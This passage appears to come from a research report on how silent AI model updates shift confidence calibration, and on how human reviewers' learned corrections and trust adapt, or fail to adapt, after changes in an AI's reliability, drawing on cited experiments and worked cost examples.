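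Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers on how much outsiders could learn from their documents and services. All nine used some kind of versioned name, but only five documented one that customers could pin, and two listed the snapshot each general name currently pointed to. Eight kept public release notes, mostly about launches and prices. Fewer than half documented changes in how existing models behaved. Seven of the companies also ran chatbots, and none disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was using. People who use a chatbot directly therefore get the least information, and they are also the least likely to run their own tests.

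Pinning keeps the model the same but not everything around it, so it wouldn't protect a customer against serving faults like those of August 2025. Customers also couldn't confirm that they were getting the model they had asked for, because none of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to check whether the model that answered was the one in its published safety tests.

Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A customer who pins still has to change models eventually, but can choose when and test the replacement first. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic checks that block any update that fails the customer's own standards until someone reviews it. To protect a reviewer's correction, those standards would have to include how often answers at each confidence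 label are right.

### How far calibration moves between versions

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison of calibration before and after a silent update, so the best evidence on calibration comes from versions with different names.

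ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a probability with every answer. Some of the questions needed careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
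|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 14.1 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 16.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 9.6 points |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points, but the calibration error halved. A user who tracked only how often the model was right would hardly have noticed the change, yet a correction learned on the older version would probably have been wrong for the newer one. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so anyone who had learned from an overconfident model to discount its confidence labels would have made their estimates worse by doing the same with Opus 4.6.

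Other changes have little effect on calibration. The same study tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Its calibration error stayed between 6.7 and 7.8 points, a difference well within the variation from run to run.

System instructions can shift calibration even when the weights stay the same. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026), models judged whether texts were faithful to their sources and stated their confidence. One version of the instructions warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past and asked it to argue both sides before deciding. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this cut the calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. If a supplier added these instructions to a tool overnight, users who had learned to discount its confidence would keep correcting for a bias that had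 largely gone.

Hsiao also found that recent models kept their accuracy under these instructions, while older models lost some. A supplier that changes the model but not its instructions may therefore change how well those instructions work.

It is hard to predict which way a newer version will change. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 openly available models with their internal probabilities. The two were more closely related in LLaMA-3.1 than in LLaMA-3, but less closely related in Qwen3 than in Qwen2.5. The average calibration error was 19.1 points before instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, and 28.7 after. OpenAI has said that each of its main updates to GPT-4o involved new training of this general kind. One more round on a finished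 model would normally change it less than the whole process does, so the rise of about 10 points is a poor guide to the size of a typical update's effect.

### What an out-of-date correction costs

Suppose the reviewer's checks always find any error, and missing an error is five times as bad as doing a check. If a check counts as a loss of 1, accepting a figure unchecked loses 5 × (1 − p) on average, where p is the probability that the figure is right. This is more than 1 when p is below 80%, so she should check any figure she thinks is less than 80% likely to be right.

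Now let an update change how often figures marked "90%" are right, while she keeps using the correction she learned before it.

| How often "90%" figures are right | What she does | Cost per figure | Cost with the right correction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was 70%, now 90% | Checks them all | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Was 90%, now 70% | Accepts them all | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The losses are equal because 70% and 90% are equally far from the threshold. An outdated correction loses her nothing unless accuracy has crossed 80%, in which case she loses 5 × |p − 0.8| per figure, where p is the new accuracy. A fall from 95% to 82% leaves her correction 13 points out but causes no loss, while a fall from 81% to 79% loses her 0.05 per figure. Being too cautious can lose her at most 0.2 × 5 = 1 per figure, the loss from an unnecessary check, whereas being too trusting can lose her up to 4 if every answer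 is wrong.

The two situations differ more in what she can see. If she still expects 70% accuracy, she is checking every figure marked "90%", so she can notice the improvement and start accepting them. If she still expects 90%, she isn't checking any of them, so she sees no change. She will go on losing 0.5 per figure until errors surface somewhere else, for example when a supplier complains about a wrong payment.

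### How many checks reveal a change

She could guard against this by spot-checking some of the figures she would normally accept. The number of checks she needs depends on the size of the change and on how sure she wants to be. Suppose she will tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real change. If she knows the old accuracy p₀ and the new accuracy is p₁, she needs about

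n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

checks, all made after the update.

| Change in accuracy | Checks needed | Outputs, if she checks one in twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 70% to 90% | 33 | 660 |
| 90% to 70% | 24 | 480 |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 2,740 |

She is already checking everything when the rise from 70% to 90% happens, so she needs only 33 outputs to get good evidence of it and wastes about 16 units. She needs about 480 outputs to get good evidence of the fall from 90% to 70%, and she loses 0.5 units on each of the 456 she doesn't check, or 228 units in all. A change half as large is much harder to detect. She loses about 1,300 units before she has good evidence of a fall from 80% to 70%.

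More frequent checks would reveal a fall sooner, but they are wasteful while the figures are still 90% right, because each spot check uses 1 unit and saves only 0.5 on average. If she checks a share r of her outputs and a fall from 90% to 70% comes once every N outputs, she wastes 0.5 × r × N units on checks before each fall and loses about 12 × (1 − r) / r units before she notices it. The total is lowest when r = √(24/N). She should check about one in twenty outputs if such a fall comes once every 9,600 outputs, or about one in six if it comes once every 1,000.

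Detecting a change is harder in practice. The formula assumes she knows the old accuracy exactly. If she has to estimate it from records, she needs about 293 checks from before the update and another 293 from after it to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. She also doesn't know when the update happened, so a tally of her last hundred checks will mix old results with new ones for some time. If she runs a fresh test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, she has a 46% chance of at least one in a year. A change in the mix of easy and hard invoices can also look like an update.

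Faults that affect only some requests are even harder to catch. Suppose 16% of requests go to the wrong server, as in the worst hour for Sonnet 4, and those answers are 30 percentage points less accurate than the rest. (Anthropic gave no figure for the loss of accuracy.) Average accuracy then falls by 4.8 points. If accuracy was 80% before the fault, she would need about 570 checks to detect the drop, and the fault might be gone long before she finished.

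Detecting that something has changed is much cheaper than measuring the effect on accuracy. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that running their hourly test on one model for a year costs 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. The test works only where the provider reveals the model's probabilities, as did 23% of the endpoints they reached through one large gateway. A reviewer without that access can still count how often each label appears. If "90%" used to appear on half of her invoices and now appears on three-quarters, either the tool or the invoices have changed. She can't tell from the count whether "90%" is still right as often as before, but she has a date from which to start a new tally.

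### When a better model lowers joint performance

An update that makes a tool more accurate can still make its users' decisions worse if the tool starts to fail on things they have learned to trust it with. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. A new version is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, where she still trusts it, so she accepts its wrong predictions.

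They call an update compatible with a user's expectations if, wherever the user trusted the old version and it was right, the new version is right too. Developers rarely know what each user trusts, so the researchers also define a compatibility score that depends only on the two versions:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

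To test whether this matters, they built an online game in which workers inspected 150 objects with an AI called Marvin. Workers could see some features of each object, such as its colour and shape, but could not work out for themselves whether it was defective. They could accept Marvin's verdict, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every verdict would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn from feedback where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

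Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a compatible update, after which all of Marvin's errors still fell within the old pattern. For example, it might now fail only on small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. Workers with the compatible update did better than workers whose Marvin never changed. Workers with the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin never changed, even though their Marvin was more accurate, because they had to learn its errors again.

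An extreme case shows how this can happen. A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails computes the answer for those 20% of objects and accepts Marvin's verdict on the other 80%, earning an average of 3.2 cents per object. Suppose the new Marvin's errors, 15% of all objects, are all among the ones she accepts. She now gains 4 cents on 65% of the objects and loses 16 cents on 15%, for an average of 0.2 cents per object. If she had forgotten what she knew about the old Marvin and accepted every verdict, she would have averaged 1 cent.

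Comparing the incompatible update with no update may slightly exaggerate the harm. The incompatible update moved Marvin's errors and made their pattern depend on three features instead of two, and the researchers found that patterns with more features are harder to learn. But the compatible update had three-feature patterns too, so the extra feature can't explain why the compatible update produced better results. The workers also saw the result of every decision, which most reviewers don't.

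Ordinary training often produces incompatible updates. The researchers trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The models trained on more data were better every time at distinguishing cases that had the outcome from those that didn't, but they scored only 0.40 to 0.76 for compatibility. To raise these scores, the researchers penalized mistakes more heavily in training when the old model had got the case right. A moderate penalty raised compatibility with little loss of performance.

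This measure depends only on the answers. If an update introduces no new errors and leaves every confidence label as it was, accuracy at each label can't fall. The reviewer's old correction might then make her too cautious, which she can discover from her own checks, but it won't make her too trusting. However, an update can also change the labels on the same answers. Suppose the old tool marks 100 figures "90%" and gets 90 of them right, and marks another 100 "50%" and gets 50 right. The new version gives the same 200 answers but marks all of them "90%". Its compatibility score is a perfect 1, yet "90%" now means 70% right, and a reviewer who kept her old correction would stop checking the 100 figures most likely to be wrong.

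## How people respond when reliability changes

The workers whose Marvin got an incompatible update had to learn its errors again. Other researchers have also changed an AI's reliability partway through an experiment and recorded how quickly people adjusted. Most changed only how often the AI was right and did not have it state its confidence, so we learn more from their results about trust in general than about how people learn to discount an AI's stated confidence.

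### When a good AI turns bad

In a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For one group, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 trials and 20% in the last ten. Liu (2026) reanalysed the results in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. This group's final moves were good 69.6% of the time in trials 11 to 20, 20.8% in the next five trials and 32.8% in the last five.

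Someone who hadn't noticed the change and accepted every suggestion would have scored 20%, and at first the group did hardly better. Their first choices, made before they saw the AI's move, did not get noticeably worse, so tiredness or harder positions can't explain the drop.

Liu also counted how many people recovered. Of the 48 whose earlier scores were high enough to compare, four (8.3%) got back to at least 90% of their own earlier level in the last five trials. This test is harsh because a player who had learned to ignore the AI completely would return to the level she could reach alone, which may be well below her level with good advice. Five moves are also a small sample. A player who used to get 70% right needed four good moves out of five, which someone with a 33% chance on each move would manage by luck about 4% of the time. The experiment ended ten trials after the change, so we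 can't tell where the recovery would have stopped.

Smaller failures may produce no visible reaction. In *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, while a hidden observer sometimes made it give flawed answers. Software scored each person's trust, based mostly on whether the person accepted the answers and partly on the person's ratings. The score didn't change after 16 of the 25 flaws.

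But the score usually stayed the same with or without a flaw, 64% of the time after one and 71% of the time on steps where the observer added nothing. When it didn't change after a flaw, the person may have missed the flaw, or seen it and still found the answer good enough to use. The score rose after five of nine corrected answers and fell after three. Ding and colleagues suggest that it can fall because a correction reveals a flaw the person had overlooked.

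Even people who are looking for a change often miss it, or see one that isn't there. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024) had 20 students watch a robot arm in virtual reality as it sorted objects into two bins. Once a student felt sure how reliable the robot was, its accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same, and the student had to say which.

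Students gave their answers after watching a median of five to seven more objects. They were right 67% of the time when accuracy had changed by 50 points and 48% of the time when it had changed by 25. When nothing had changed, they were right 36% of the time, barely better than guessing among three answers. It was somewhat reasonable for them to report a change when unsure, because most trials contained one.

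Six objects are too few to distinguish a robot that sorts 75% of objects correctly from one that sorts 50% correctly. The first will get four or fewer out of six right 47% of the time, and the second will get four or more right 34% of the time. Students who watched for longer were right more often. Students weren't reliably quicker to notice falls in the robot's accuracy than rises, although other researchers had found that failures affect trust more than successes do.

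### After a bad spell

In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the AI went back to its normal behaviour after its five confidently wrong answers and kept to it for 45 more questions. Bets stayed low throughout. The two-cent gap described earlier is between groups; within the group that saw the errors, bets fell by about 1.4 cents. Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of errors:

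| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments of the AI after question 40 | Earnings per question once the errors were over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

A single error made no reliable difference to bets, and bets fell no further after five errors. By the last 20 questions, people who had seen five errors judged the AI's answers nearly as well as people who had seen none. The experiment's settings imply that nobody could expect to judge more than about 91% of answers correctly from the confidence labels, so these people had almost nothing left to relearn. They still bet 1.5 cents less per question than people who had seen no errors.

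Their caution reduced their winnings. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains 0.8 cents on average for each cent she bets, so she should bet the full ten cents. But the caution was understandable, since a person who has watched an AI fail five times in a row can't know that it won't do so again.

Another group saw the AI give five correct answers with only 10% to 40% confidence. Their bets fell less than those of people who had seen confident errors, but their earnings fell almost as much. They earned 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with no disruption. An AI that is underconfident for a while may therefore do little damage to trust but still make people's decisions worse, perhaps because they start to second-guess its low confidence ratings.

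Bets reflect both what people expect and how much risk they will take. In *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability*, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022) asked participants directly what they expected. Participants classified ships with the help of an automated aid, saw the correct answer each time, and then gave the probability that the aid would be right about the next ship. In one experiment, the aid's accuracy switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In another, it started at 90%, dropped to 30%, 50% or 70% for 40 ships, and returned to 90% for the last 80. The researchers did not tell participants when the accuracy changed.

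Participants' estimates of the aid's reliability followed its actual reliability, but they lagged behind it and changed too little. After a period of low reliability, people gave lower estimates even when the aid was performing well again. People were generally more willing to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than they were, but after low reliability, their estimates became less predictive of how often they accepted its advice.

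Slow learning could explain the lower estimates, even if people give failures no extra weight. Suppose someone moves her estimate 5% of the way towards each new outcome, whether it is good or bad. If the aid's reliability drops from 90% to 30% for 40 ships, her estimate will fall from 90% to about 38% on average. Ten ships after the aid has recovered, her estimate will still be only 59%, and after 40 ships it will be 83%.

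### Fast and slow learning

A person who learns slowly will be wrong for a long time after a real change, but one who learns quickly will overreact to chance errors. The best speed depends on how often the AI changes. In an environment that changes often, which psychologists call volatile, old outcomes are a poor guide to the next one.

To find out how people handle this, psychologists later fitted eight models of learning to the estimates of 240 people from the two ship experiments and a third like them. The model that fit best overall, and in seven of the eight groups, combines two prediction-error processes of the kind described earlier, one slow and one fast. Each produces a running estimate. In this model, people normally report the slow estimate but switch to the fast one when the two differ enough to suggest that something may have changed.

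Suppose both estimates stand at 90%. The slow learner moves 5% of the way towards each outcome, the fast one moves 30% of the way, and the person switches when they differ by more than 20 points. (These settings are invented.)

| What happens next | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | What the person reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is wrong once | 86% | 63% | 63% |
| It is then right | 86% | 74% | 86% |
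| Or it is wrong a second time | 81% | 44% | 44% |

One error causes a sharp dip in the estimate of an aid's reliability that disappears after the next right answer, while a run of errors lowers the estimate and keeps it low. Participants' estimates reacted strongly to whatever the aid had just done, but also drifted slowly towards its real reliability. A model with a single learning speed couldn't reproduce both patterns.

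An account that treated the aid's reliability as fixed and weighed all past outcomes equally fit few people. Among those whose estimates clearly favoured one account, it was the best description of at most 9% in any group. A Bayesian model did better in Boorman and colleagues' asset task, but the forecasters there did have fixed accuracy, so people may learn differently when they have reason to expect change. In the experiment where accuracy dropped to 30%, the aid was 90% accurate for 40 ships, 30% for the next 40 and 90% for another 40. By then, a person who averaged all the outcomes would estimate its accuracy at 70%, although it was back at 90%.

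The two-speed account describes the groups better than it describes every individual. Some people changed their estimates only in occasional large steps. Others were best described by a model with no learning. They made up 7% to 47% of the clear cases, depending on the group, and their share was highest in the group where accuracy dropped only from 90% to 70%. That drop may be too small for many people to react to, or some of them may not have been paying attention.

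If the invoice reviewer learns in this way, her trust in the tool will fall too far after its latest mistake and adjust too slowly after an update. However, participants in these experiments saw no confidence labels and tracked only the aid's overall reliability. Nobody knows whether people also keep two estimates of what a 90% label means, one that updates quickly and one that updates slowly.

### When an AI starts badly and improves

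Trust can also depend on the order in which people see good and bad advice. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, gave people 300 trials of judging which colour was more common in an image, with advice from an automated aid. Trust fell in the group whose aid dropped from 100% to 50% accuracy, but it also fell in the group whose aid improved from 50% to 100%. Trust grew as the aid improved only when the aid started at 70%.

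An aid that is right half the time when there are two possible answers does no better than chance, so people had good reason to stop relying on it. In an account published by Dalhousie University, where the lab is based, the researchers say that trust kept falling even after the aid became perfect. They add that participants got no feedback on their performance. Someone who has decided that the aid is useless and never learns which answers were right is unlikely to find out that it has improved.

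Feedback did not solve the problem in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025), a similar experiment in which 80 people saw the correct answer after every trial. Trust stayed flat in both groups, although Holland and Neyedli had expected it to follow reliability. People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, even at the end, when it was guessing and the other group's aid was perfect. The analysis seems to have treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent, which would make this difference between groups look more certain than it is. Still, there was no sign that the two groups' ratings crossed over, as they should have if trust had followed reliability.

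Their participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system". Participants in the ship experiments gave a probability instead, and those estimates did change. A person can think an aid will probably get the next case right and still be unwilling to say she trusts it, especially if she remembers it guessing. Trust ratings may therefore make people seem slower to learn than they are.

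A third measure is what people do with the advice. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, used the same rising and falling reliability without feedback and had participants answer before and after seeing the advice. Trust stayed flat in both groups. But when the aid disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer slightly more often as it got better and slightly less often as it got worse. The switching rate changed by about 10 points in one group and 15 in the other, while the aid's accuracy changed by 50. Neither trend was statistically reliable on its own, but the difference between them was.

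Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence on the aid followed its reliability even though trust did not. A simpler possibility is that people's view of the aid never changed. Suppose someone's first answers are right 75% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the aid's. When the aid is right half the time, she is right in 75% of their disagreements. When it is right 90% of the time, she is right in only 25% of them, and when it is perfect, she is never right. If she feels less sure when she is wrong, and defers to the aid when unsure, she will switch more often as the aid improves, even if she has learned nothing about it.

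### Updates that people know about

In all of these experiments the change came without warning. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how people decide whether to accept an update they know about. Their 280 participants watched a software agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected its moves. After each of five rounds of corrections, they got an updated agent. Most could watch the old and new versions side by side and keep whichever they preferred. The researchers told them an update could make the agent better or worse.

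Some participants saw both versions of the agent on the board where they had just made their corrections. They recognised only 42.0% of the updates that made the agent worse across a range of boards, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Others saw the two versions on a board chosen to maximise the difference in their scores, and they recognised 72.7%.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to a habit of assuming that feedback helps. The comparison was also misleading. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent on the board with the corrections, but only 65% improved it across all the boards. A person who accepted a harmful update may have correctly judged what she had seen. The invoice reviewer would make the same mistake if she tested a new version on the invoice the old one had just misread. Participants didn't notice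 the difference either, since both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen.

Simply telling people that a model has been updated may still affect their trust in it. Solomon and colleagues cite earlier work in which this helped repair trust after failures. Such a notice could raise trust in a bad update as easily as in a good one.

### Workers with information of their own

The most encouraging evidence comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, in the United States, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they could see a risk score from 1 to 20 that a statistical model calculated from public records. A technical fault set some of the model's inputs to zero, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had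 seen with the scores they should have seen.

The staff did use the tool. Among cases that the correct score would have marked for near-automatic investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. But they didn't follow it blindly. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the staff had picked up real risk. (Nobody can say what investigators would have found in the families they never visited.)

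Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated overrated cases less often than correctly rated ones only at the top of the scale. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a case that the tool had marked for near-automatic investigation. They investigated 66% of all such cases, and still investigated 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake.

These workers had not learned a discount for the tool's scores. A discount would have applied equally to every score of 12, but they treated some cases scored 12 differently from others. They could hear the call and open the family's records, including those the tool had read as zero. A worker who weighed the score against the file would have investigated more of the underrated cases without suspecting that the tool was faulty.

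De-Arteaga and colleagues think this independent information was a key reason for the good results, along with the staff's experience making these decisions before the tool existed. They couldn't test either explanation, because every worker had access to the records. They also don't know whether staff who joined later, and had always worked with the score, would have done as well.

Having one's own opinion is clearly not enough. The chess players chose a move before they saw the AI's suggestion, and their results still collapsed. But they had only the same board position as the AI to go on, whereas the call workers had information that the faulty score had left out.

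Expertise may help in a different way. Liu also reanalysed two studies in which people judged pictures before and after seeing AI advice. In one, non-experts judged art, and in the other, dermatology professionals with an average of more than 15 years' experience judged skin conditions. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 points among the art judges and by 7 among the dermatology professionals.

| | Art judges | Dermatology professionals |
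|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 85% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer when the AI was right | 31% | 10% |

The professionals resisted bad advice better, but they also ignored more of the good advice. They may have been less likely to change their minds, whatever the advice. The tasks and the people differed in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of expertise. In the art study, the people who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right.

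People may also use their own information selectively. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. Like the call workers, the judges had information about the case that the recommendation didn't include. They tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but in cases of violent crime they were more likely to go along with mistakenly lenient ones.

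Independent information is therefore a plausible reason the call workers did better than the chess players, but the size of the change in reliability may also have mattered. The call workers' tool remained useful overall, and most of its faulty scores were close to the correct ones, whereas the chess AI went from mostly right to mostly wrong in a single trial.

### A change in accuracy or a change in bias

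A person's rule for discounting an AI's confidence can go out of date because the AI's accuracy changes, or because its confidence labels change while its accuracy stays the same. The second kind of change affects only the bias, meaning how overconfident or underconfident the AI is. Someone who only counts right and wrong answers can notice a change in accuracy, but not a change in the labels.

The chess, ship, colour and robot experiments all changed the AI's accuracy, so a person could respond correctly by trusting the AI more or less overall, without learning anything about its stated confidence.

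Dhuliawala and colleagues showed confidence labels, but they changed accuracy at the same time. Their AI was normally right 70% of the time, but the five answers it gave with too much confidence were all wrong, and the five it gave with too little were all right. Bets after the confident errors may have fallen because the AI had sounded too sure, or just because it had been wrong five times in a row. The study had no group that saw five wrong answers with ordinary labels, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

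Their baseline was biased too. They call the AI's normal behaviour calibrated because its right answers mostly had higher confidence labels than its wrong ones. By the definition used here, it was underconfident, because its stated confidence averaged about 57% while it was right 70% of the time. Participants who learned to read the labels well in the first ten questions had therefore already begun learning to adjust them upward.

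A related kind of bias can change without affecting accuracy. An automated aid that looks for targets can be biased towards false alarms or towards missed targets with the same overall accuracy. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* found that trust did not differ between versions with low and high false-alarm rates when overall reliability was the same. Trust ratings may therefore be a poor way to detect a change in bias. However, this bias is in the aid's answers rather than in its stated confidence in them.

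None of these researchers taught people to discount a steadily biased AI's confidence and then changed only the bias, and no other published experiment seems to have done so. Li and Steyvers's dot task would suit such an experiment well because its overconfident, standard and underconfident AIs differed only in the level of their confidence labels, but no participant switched between them.

Their results allow a rough prediction of what would happen if someone did and kept using the cut-off she had learned. The prediction assumes that she always picks the answer she thinks is more likely to be correct.

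| Learned on | Then meets | What she would get wrong | Accuracy at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident AI | Standard AI | Rejects about a quarter of right answers | About 88% |
| Overconfident AI | Underconfident AI | Rejects nearly nine in ten right answers | About 56% |
| Underconfident AI | Overconfident AI | Accepts nearly all wrong answers | About 51% |

The best possible score is 97% in every case, so an old correction could make a very informative AI almost useless to her. With feedback after every judgment, she could start to relearn immediately. Nobody has measured how many trials that would take, or whether it would take longer than learning the first correction did.

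## Whether telling users about the bias improves decisions

People need to see outcomes to relearn how to correct for an AI's confidence, and most users seldom do. A simpler remedy would be to tell them how the AI's confidence is biased. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their city-photograph experiment, only about a quarter of people noticed that their AI was overconfident or underconfident. They then repeated the experiment, this time telling participants about the bias.

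### What people did with the warning

The second experiment had 126 participants, 42 for each version of the AI. As before, each version was right on 70% of the photographs, but their average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%. Before the ten practice photographs, participants read a statement about their AI. For the overconfident version, the statement explained what "overconfident" means and gave the example of an AI whose confidence is 90% but which is right only 70% of the time. Participants had to stay on the page for at least ten seconds and tick a box to confirm that they understood. After each practice photograph, they learned whether their final answer was right, and after all ten, they learned how accurate they and the AI had been. They got no feedback on the thirty photographs that followed.

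This time 74% of people with the overconfident AI recognised its bias, as did 76% of those with the underconfident one. These rates are less impressive given that the correct answer had been on their screens, and about a quarter gave a different one ten photographs after ticking the box. Some may have relied on their own impression, although ten photographs are too few to reveal a 10-point bias.

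In the table, misuse means following the AI's wrong answers and disuse means rejecting its right ones. The last column shows how much more accurate people's final answers were than their first ones.

| AI | Help | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | No | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| Overconfident | Yes | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |
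| Underconfident | No | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| Underconfident | Yes | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Calibrated | No | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| Calibrated | Yes | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |

With the overconfident AI, help reduced misuse but increased disuse, and people gained about as little from the AI as before. With the underconfident AI, help did not reliably change any of these measures. Help also lowered people's average trust rating for the AI's answers, from 5.2 to 4.4 for the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 for the underconfident one, although the answers were just as accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, seeing too much confidence as arrogance and too little as a lack of skill.

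People seem to have corrected too much for the overconfident AI and too little for the underconfident one. Someone who corrected perfectly would adopt about 59% of the advice from each AI, as people with the calibrated AI did, because all three were equally accurate and differed mainly in their average confidence. People with the overconfident AI needed to lower their adoption rate by 11 percentage points to reach that level, but they lowered it by 23. People with the underconfident AI needed to raise theirs by 18 points, but they raised it by only 4.

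Both results would follow if the help did two things: produce a correction of about 14 points in the right direction, and lower adoption by about 10 points whichever way the AI was biased. With the overconfident AI the two effects add up, and with the underconfident AI they nearly cancel. (This assumes that each effect was equally large in both groups, which may not be true.)

The example in the statement could also have misled people, because it described a 20-point gap, twice the real one. Anyone who took it literally would have read 80% as 60% and been 10 points too low instead of 10 points too high. But the statement about the underconfident AI also had a 20-point example, and those participants corrected far too little.

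The evidence that help failed is weaker than the evidence that bias does harm. Li and colleagues assigned people at random to the three AIs, but not to help or no help, which they tested in separate experiments. With help, the gain from using the overconfident AI was 0.8 points higher, with a margin of error of about 3 points, so help may have had a modest benefit. Participants also got the statement and the feedback together, so the effect of the statement alone is unknown.

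### Correcting on purpose

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke argued in 1994 that a person can undo an unwanted influence on her judgment only if she is aware of it, wants to correct for it, knows its direction and size, and has enough control over her judgment to make the adjustment. A warning that an AI is overconfident makes her aware of the bias and its direction, but she has to guess its size.

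Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model describes how people make that guess. They rely on their own theory of how something is biasing them and adjust in the opposite direction by as much as the theory implies. They therefore overshoot if the theory exaggerates the bias, and create a bias if there was none.

In the invoice records, the tool's unadjusted labels are off by 10.5 points on average. A reviewer who is told only that the tool is overconfident has to guess how much to subtract from every label. Subtracting 5 points reduces the average error to 7.5 points. Subtracting anywhere from 10 to 15 reduces it to 4.5, the lowest she can reach by subtracting the same amount from every label. If she subtracts more than 21, the average error is larger than if she had ignored the warning.

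A user could also be wrong about what kind of bias the AI has. Li and colleagues' participants seem to have believed that an AI with misleading confidence also gives worse answers. Giving them a more precise figure for the overconfidence wouldn't necessarily have corrected this belief.

### When an adviser's bias is disclosed

Researchers have studied warnings about bias for longer with human advisers who have a conflict of interest than with AI. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that people discount biased advice too little even after the conflict is disclosed, and that disclosure can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes the experiment in full.

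The 147 participants were students. Some estimated the value of the coins in six jars, which they saw for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. The others were advisers, who examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value for the estimators. One group of advisers earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, and the rest earned more when it was too high. Some of the advisers paid for high answers had a note in large bold type under their suggestion, explaining how they earned money.

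| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
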